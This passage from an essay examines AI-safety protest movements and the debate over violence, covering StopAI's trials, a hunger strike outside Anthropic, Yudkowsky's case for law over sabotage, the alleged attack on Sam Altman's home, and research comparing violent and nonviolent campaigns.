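Kirchner and Reichstadter had been due to stand trial with Wynd Kaufmyn, a woman in her late sixties, but the court postponed the trial, and Kaufmyn became the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, for her part in the blockade of February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public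 safety to achieve their aims. The protesters had broken nothing, but they had chained the entrance shut, which can endanger the people inside.

Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, of which about a week remained after time served. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) describes it as the first conviction for protesting against AI. Kaufmyn had said beforehand that she was willing to go to jail, and she said she would keep organising from there. But her willingness to accept punishment hasn't brought StopAI many followers. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes the group as loosely organised and says it has struggled to win support in San Francisco, despite growing public anger about data centres.

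### The hunger strike outside Anthropic

A hunger strike is about the most extreme non-destructive protest these activists now use. Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reports that about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November 2026, the day the AI company went public. A few days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. A second person joined on the second day, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) reports that the strike reached its tenth day on 2 December.

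Callender wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Any one of eight conditions would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). For example, Anthropic could spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender also asked for a notice titled "AI might kill everyone" on every Anthropic product. The strike would also end if Callender's health fell below limits set in advance, or if some other work became a better use of time, according to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026). Hunger strikers don't usually promise to stop if the harm outweighs the good.

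Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days in 2025, and some people who shared his fears doubted it would help. One commenter in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a discussion among effective altruists, argued that a hunger strike works either by coercing its target or by attracting attention. Reichstadter clearly couldn't coerce Anthropic, and the commenter thought he would mostly reach people who already agreed with him. The objection about attention is weaker now, since several news outlets have covered Callender's strike and the risks of AI are better known.

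Another commenter, writing elsewhere, called a hunger strike borderline violent because a death would place enormous guilt on AI developers. That stretches the word "violent" too far, because although a hunger strike puts moral pressure on a company, the company can refuse without losing anything it owns, and the physical harm falls on the person who chose it. This self-inflicted harm also makes the tactic potentially dangerous in a movement whose members believe everyone may soon die. Pho describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

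### Yudkowsky's argument for law

Critics often treat that gap as hypocrisy. They argue that if these people really believed AI would kill everyone, they would be attacking AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers this argument at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after the attack on Altman's home. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence.

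Yudkowsky admits that he is asking for force, since a law against building superintelligence would ultimately rest on governments' power to punish people who break it. But he argues that in a country that works well, state force comes from a few known sources, and people can learn the rules and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes doesn't expect the tax office to send armed men. Private violence has no such rules, so nobody can be sure how to stay safe from it. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face the same law as everyone else and to have no other violence to fear.

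Yudkowsky argues that the law would also have to apply everywhere. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would usually let them decide. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so cities and countries can set their own rules about it. But superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in California, so he thinks only an international agreement would be enough.

Yudkowsky's most notorious sentence comes from a 2023 article in TIME, where he called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics have since quoted him as calling for people to bomb data centres. He says he meant states enforcing an existing ban after diplomacy had failed, and that the words "rogue" and "airstrike" made this clear. I agree, since private citizens don't carry out airstrikes. But the proposal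 is alarming even when read correctly. The article also said that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. In the later essay he applies this to North Korea, arguing that if warnings failed, the allies should destroy an unmonitored data centre there with conventional weapons, even though the country might retaliate with nuclear ones. He thinks that making this threat plainly makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out.

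MIRI has published a draft treaty along the same lines. Governments would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. In the 1940s, people who feared a nuclear war built a system of treaties rather than attacking uranium-mining companies to show how strongly they believed in the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported that system despite hating each other.

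But states don't always deserve this much trust. A commenter on the essay points to the English Civil War, in which Parliament used force against Charles I because he was violating the country's own norms. Governments can also be unpredictable, and they can crush people who try to hold them to account. Yudkowsky says his distinction is about well-functioning states, and he grants that a predictable law can be terribly unjust. It is also doubtful that the distinction fits an airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty, because that country would not see the attack as lawful.

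If AI companies captured their governments and no election or court could restrain them, citizens would have a stronger claim to resist. But that wouldn't make sabotage any more useful for preventing extinction, because a saboteur in one country still couldn't enforce a ban in another. State capture is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's proposed treaty than for his argument against sabotage, because if governments can't be persuaded to act, there may be nobody left who can stop superintelligence.

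### Would sabotage at least buy time?

The next step in the argument is that everyone in the industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Yudkowsky thinks Google would fire him and replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it could no longer use. If a researcher died before making a discovery, another would make it a few months later.

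Partial success is also worth much less against AI than against climate change. In Yudkowsky's example, if 5 percent of AI research stopped, superintelligence would still kill everyone a little later, instead of sparing 5 percent of them. The delay would be less than 5 percent, because research doesn't slow down in proportion to the number of people doing it.

This is convincing about executives and researchers, but less so about equipment, because buildings and machines can take a long time to replace. A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, asks why it assumes that attackers would target researchers and not infrastructure. Yudkowsky also accepts that less research would mean slightly more time, and people who campaign for a pause can hardly say that extra time is worthless. So replaceability shows that sabotage can't prevent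 extinction by itself, but a delay might still help someone else prevent it.

A delay caused by sabotage is useful only if governments and researchers can use the time, and an attack would probably make their work harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that China's government, which tolerates no violence by private groups, would stop dealing with any movement linked to attacks. AI companies might cancel outside audits and treat employees who raise safety concerns as security risks. Politicians would avoid meeting campaigners. Frightened executives might speed up development in the hope of reaching safety through better technology. Hospitals and emergency services may use the same data centres as an AI company, so damage could kill people who have nothing to do with AI.

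Nearly all of these are guesses, and the post offers little evidence for them. The commenter reasonably objects that the public might distinguish a militant faction from the rest of the movement, as it sometimes does with environmentalists. But a saboteur also has to guess, and must be right about more things. The damage must cause a real delay, other companies must not make up for it, and somebody must use the time well enough to outweigh the backlash. Damaging one site would cause a delay of weeks or months at best. A campaign that caused years of delay would look more like a war than a protest, because it would have to operate in many countries and avoid being stopped by the police in all of them.

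### Why "it would not work" is not enough

Even if all this is right, "it would not work" sounds like a poor reason not to attack people or their property. Yudkowsky compares a desperate attacker to the parent of a child with cancer who starts killing puppies. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. The comparison is effective against the idea that a terrible act must help because it is terrible. But most people would also say that killing puppies is wrong in itself.

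Yudkowsky deliberately argues that violence would fail. He says that some readers won't believe people on his side have morals, but can still see that violence wouldn't work. Delmas and Manson both accept that whether an act would work bears on whether it is right. But a person who rejects violence only because it would fail has no reason to hold back once they think they have found an attack that would work. PauseAI's view that attacks on people are wrong in themselves doesn't have this weakness.

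Many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who try to reason more accurately, judge acts largely by their consequences. But they distinguish this from naive consequentialism, which means acting on one's own estimate of the best outcome while ignoring error, side effects and moral rules. They would therefore not accept sabotage just because they estimated that it would do more good than harm.

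One reason is that people are bad at judging their own motives. In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued that humans evolved to find sincere-sounding reasons for doing things that benefit themselves. Many people have felt certain that they had to break the rules for everybody's good and been wrong, so he recommends keeping some rules even when breaking them seems to do more good. Such a rule may occasionally forbid an act that would have helped. Its defenders accept this because a rule with an exception for whenever the stakes seem high enough isn't really a rule. People who believe human survival is at stake could always use that exception.

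Another reason, which doesn't depend on bias, is the "unilateralist's curse", which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper. Suppose many people could each carry out a harmful act alone, and each decides independently whether it would do good. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding that it would, the chance that at least one of *n* people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 people and a 1 percent chance of error each, the chance is about 95 percent. The act is likely to happen even though nearly everyone judges correctly, because the person who is most mistaken can go ahead alone. Real people influence each other's judgement, so the exact figure means little, but the problem remains. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think before acting, even if they remain convinced that they are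 right.

A movement also loses trust when its members break rules for the greater good. Effective altruists learned this in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. People still argue about whether he was following a crude version of the movement's ideas or was simply dishonest, but many effective altruists who had nothing to do with the fraud had to answer for it. Campaigners who want companies to admit inspectors and rival governments to sign treaties need to keep their word even when it is inconvenient.

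Someone who expects extinction anyway may feel there is no trust left to lose. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* replies that the odds can always get worse, and that a rise in the risk from 98 to 99 percent would be a catastrophic loss. This is correct if survival matters as much as the saboteur believes. But a one-point fall would be just as valuable, so the reply depends on the prediction that violence would raise the risk.

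AI safety leaders almost unanimously condemn violence in public, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because anyone who privately disagreed would have good reason to keep quiet. This weakens the advice to give weight to what others think. Another commenter on the post points out that supporters of terrorism are unlikely to speak up to correct the post. The post's author admits to leaving out the best case for violence, partly for fear that someone would quote it out of context. However, a would-be saboteur is in a worse position, because they have to keep the plan secret from most of the people who could tell them what is wrong with it.

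## Do warnings of extinction lead to attacks, and do attacks help the cause?

The attack on Sam Altman's home took place in the early hours of 10 April 2026. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb that set a gate alight. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was injured.

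According to Villalobos, he was carrying a document in three parts. In the first, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he named AI executives and investors. The second discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The U.S. Attorney's Office says he also asked others to join him (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

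Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges, one of which carries five to 20 years in prison, and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, Newsday (2026) reported. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now being treated, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The allegations had not been tested at trial.

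Ward had earlier called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). The only damage at the house was to a gate. But if the document says what the FBI alleges, the intended target was a person, and setting fire to a home at night could kill people whatever the attacker intends. The case is therefore a poor guide to what kind of person would damage an empty building site, or to how the public would react to them.

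### What he wrote, and to whom

Moreno-Gama published six long essays online between January and March. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one, "A Eulogy for Man", which compares building advanced AI to inviting conquest by a more advanced civilisation. It also praises a "Warrior" who is willing to die and kill for his ideas. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) reports that his writings also accused Altman, without evidence, of serious crimes.

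He had been in contact with both of the main protest groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone promoting a petition could have written the same sentence, though out of context it now looks sinister.

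PauseAI says he had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a fierce criticism of the movement published by Garry's List, says he held six "community roles" within PauseAI. Both claims could be true, because a "role" on Discord is a label attached to an account, and many servers let users pick their own.

On StopAI's forum, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to a StopAI statement quoted by Goldman, he received a firm "yes" and stopped posting. Journalists at Longview Investigations noticed the question and wrote to him. He told them he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. When they interviewed him in January, they asked whether people should stop extinction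 by any means necessary. He paused for a long time and said "no comment". They also asked whether someone should kill Altman, and he said that one person wouldn't make much of a dent.

### A councillor's front door

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who supported a proposed data centre. The gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son, but neither was hurt. The attacker left a note on the doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Opposition to data centres was already widespread in the county, but this was the first time it had turned violent, and Gibson said he still supported the project (Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*, 2026).

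The note is weak evidence of a motive, but it doesn't mention extinction. Someone angry about a building in their neighbourhood could pick up a gun without believing that AI will end the world. That source of violence would remain even if every campaigner stopped talking about extinction.

It is also easy to see a pattern of attacks before the facts are clear. Two days after the firebombing, a local newspaper reported a second attack on Altman's home, and police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun. An OpenAI spokesperson then said the incident was unrelated to Altman.

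### Did the warnings cause the attack?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, thinks warnings of extinction are partly to blame for attacks. When prominent figures such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, she told Goldman, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". She argues that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, though she doesn't accuse these figures of calling for violence.

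There is some evidence that warnings of extinction can lead to attacks. Moreno-Gama told Longview Investigations that he was drawn in by the arguments of Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, and that the other side mostly had no good answers. If he did what prosecutors allege, it is hard to believe he would have done it without hearing that AI might kill everyone.

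Even if the warnings contributed to the attack, they would be one cause among several. The suspect's lawyers say he was psychotic. He had also noticed that many people excused what Mangione was accused of, and he called this "interesting". Altman at first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him that he had called "incendiary", a word he later took back. Some of the best-known warnings also came from the people the suspect is accused of threatening. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that in 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Weiss-Blatt could fairly reply that signing one sentence is different from telling an audience every week that the end is near.

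Garry's List goes too far in calling the attack a "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. Very many people have heard these warnings, and almost none have attacked anyone. But if the warnings pushed one listener in ten million to violence, an audience of tens of millions would probably include a few such people, and nobody could identify them in advance. This version of Weiss-Blatt's charge may well be true. It would also be true of warnings about climate change, abortion or immigration, and it gives campaigners a reason to speak carefully. Whether they should stop giving the warnings depends mostly on whether the danger is real, which an attack can't settle.

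Lubrano told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign about AI. He thinks ignoring their concerns is more dangerous, because resentment then grows and a few people at the margins turn to extreme behaviour.

### Would a true believer use violence?

Some critics make nearly the opposite charge, which Yudkowsky's essay answers. They argue that violence would be logical if campaigners believed their own warnings, so those who condemn it must be lying or cowardly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* collects examples, many from accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. One asked Holly Elmore why she didn't bomb a data centre if stopping AI was so important. Another told campaigners to have the courage of their convictions or shut up.

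Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, regards this as a trap. Campaigners who endorse violence are treated as dangerous people who must be stopped, while those who reject it are treated as insincere and safe to ignore. He answers that violence is ineffective and would be immoral even if it worked. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, replies that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Mowshowitz says campaigners spend more time on effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees about the morality.

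Like Yudkowsky's, this argument does not rule out violence that would work, so it also needs Mowshowitz's moral claim. But the critics' argument fails either way, because people often believe that something terrible is happening and still refuse to kill over it. Many opponents of abortion sincerely think it is the killing of children, and very few of them attack clinics.

The logical charge may also be more dangerous than the warnings, because it presents violence to frightened people as the way to prove they mean what they say. In the document the FBI describes, Moreno-Gama wrote that he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". This is the same idea, though there is no sign that he got it from accelerationists.

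### Which words to drop

Mowshowitz still wants a few campaigners to stop calling AI developers "evil" or "murderers", even if they think the words are accurate. He also wants them to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, or that attacks are the inevitable result of nobody stopping the companies. He calls Guido Reichstadter's statement about the attack "quite bad" but doesn't quote it, so readers can't tell from his essay whether the statement by Reichstadter, whom StopAI had already removed, excused the attack. He also objects to PauseAI describing itself as the peaceful path that prevents such extremes, because he thinks this risks inflaming tensions for little gain.

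He would keep any sincere statement about cause and effect. Someone who believes that building superintelligence will kill everyone should say so, and may give a probability. Calling the people who build it mass murderers is different, because it gives listeners someone to punish.

This advice is sensible and easy for campaigners to follow, but it wouldn't satisfy Weiss-Blatt. She objects, among other things, to a documentary in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive AI smarter than humans. The sign blames nobody and would pass Mowshowitz's test. Their real disagreement is over whether people may say plainly, and often, that AI could kill everyone.

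Some reactions to the attack went further than Weiss-Blatt's. The commentator Shoshana Weissmann wrote that "those promoting the idea of AI ending humanity are contributing to this" and that it had to stop. Mowshowitz says a White House official also equated talk of the consequences of superintelligence with incitement. Federal prosecutors made a more careful claim, about Moreno-Gama rather than people who share his fears. They said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he was trying to change public policy or coerce officials.

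PauseAI argues that discrediting peaceful campaigners would make attacks more likely, because frightened people would then act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Lubrano's warning about treating critics as extremists is similar. This argument is plausible but as hard to prove as Weiss-Blatt's theory, and Moreno-Gama's case doesn't fit either one neatly. He had access to two peaceful groups but didn't join in the work of either. The moderators were right to warn him, but when a forum bans talk of violence, its moderators also lose track of the people who want to talk about it. The stronger reason not to treat campaigners as extremists is that they have done nothing wrong.

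### Do violent movements win?

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and that soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides when nobody is attacking them.

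We can learn little about sabotage from this, because the violent campaigns were mostly armed insurgencies, and a campaign could count as nonviolent even if some of its supporters rioted or damaged property. Malm emphasizes this last point when he argues that the history of peaceful movements leaves out their militants. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley later found that riots in undemocratic countries were associated with moves towards democracy. But people under a dictatorship have fewer alternatives than people who object to a data centre in Ohio.

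Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 is more relevant because it concerns voters in a democracy. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow used differences in rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people indoors, so wetter places had fewer riots for reasons unrelated to their politics. He found that the riots probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide that year's presidential election.

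Those riots included arson and looting as well as violence against people, so the study can't show what property damage does by itself. Riots also don't always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, in which more than 50 people died, local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools. The rioters' grievance was well known by then, and many voters seem to have responded to it.

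Experiments can separate the effects of different tactics more cleanly, though they measure what people say after reading about a protest and not how they vote. A 2021 meta-analysis by Seyed Nima Orazani and colleagues found that nonviolent movements won more support from outsiders than violent ones did. In six experiments, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested tactics that were milder but still extreme, including vandalising property and blocking highways, and found that people were less supportive of movements that used them. This is some of the most direct evidence on property damage, and it suggests that sabotage would make the saboteurs' own group less popular.

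### Radicals and moderates

A group can become less popular and still help its cause. Radicals can raise or lower support for their movement's moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. They might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might discredit the whole movement.

Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement. The effect came from radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, not from radical demands. All participants read the same description of the moderate group, but it seemed less radical to those who had also read about a group with radical tactics.

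Surveys about Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, found something similar outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues questioned 1,415 people before and after the group disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group, and a UN climate summit opened the same week, so the protest may not have caused the increased support. The protest also blocked a road without damaging property, so the survey tested only the effect of disruption.

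Some of those researchers work at Social Change Lab, which has links to effective altruism, and their results give AI safety activists a reason to take radical flanks seriously. Mowshowitz says of violence that "nothing hurts your cause more", which is more confident than the evidence allows. But the experiments favoured the moderates, because participants read about two clearly separate groups. After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". Elmore, who had travelled to Washington to meet members of Congress, ended up answering questions about him, and Valerie Sizemore said some StopAI members were anxious about being associated with the attack. Moderates benefit from the contrast only if people notice it. PauseAI and StopAI have similar names and some shared history, and both talk about extinction, so they would have trouble keeping their distance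 from a saboteur who did the same.

### What the public thinks of attacks

Some people cheered the attack on Altman's home. Longview Investigations quotes a social media post saying it "should be a nightly occurrence", and Mowshowitz was most frightened by Instagram comments from people with no apparent connection to AI safety. These comments don't show how many people approved.

The nearest comparison is the killing of Brian Thompson. In an Emerson College poll in December 2024, 17 percent of American voters called the killer's actions acceptable, including 41 percent of those under 30. But in four survey experiments with 4,904 people, Sean Westwood and colleagues found that vague questions and inattentive respondents greatly inflate apparent support for political violence. Their median estimate was 2.9 percent, compared with a median of 18.5 percent for earlier estimates.

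Neither figure measures support for attacks on AI companies. A useful poll would ask separately about shooting at a councillor's door, burning an occupied building and damaging an empty one, because someone horrified by the shooting might not mind damage to an empty building.
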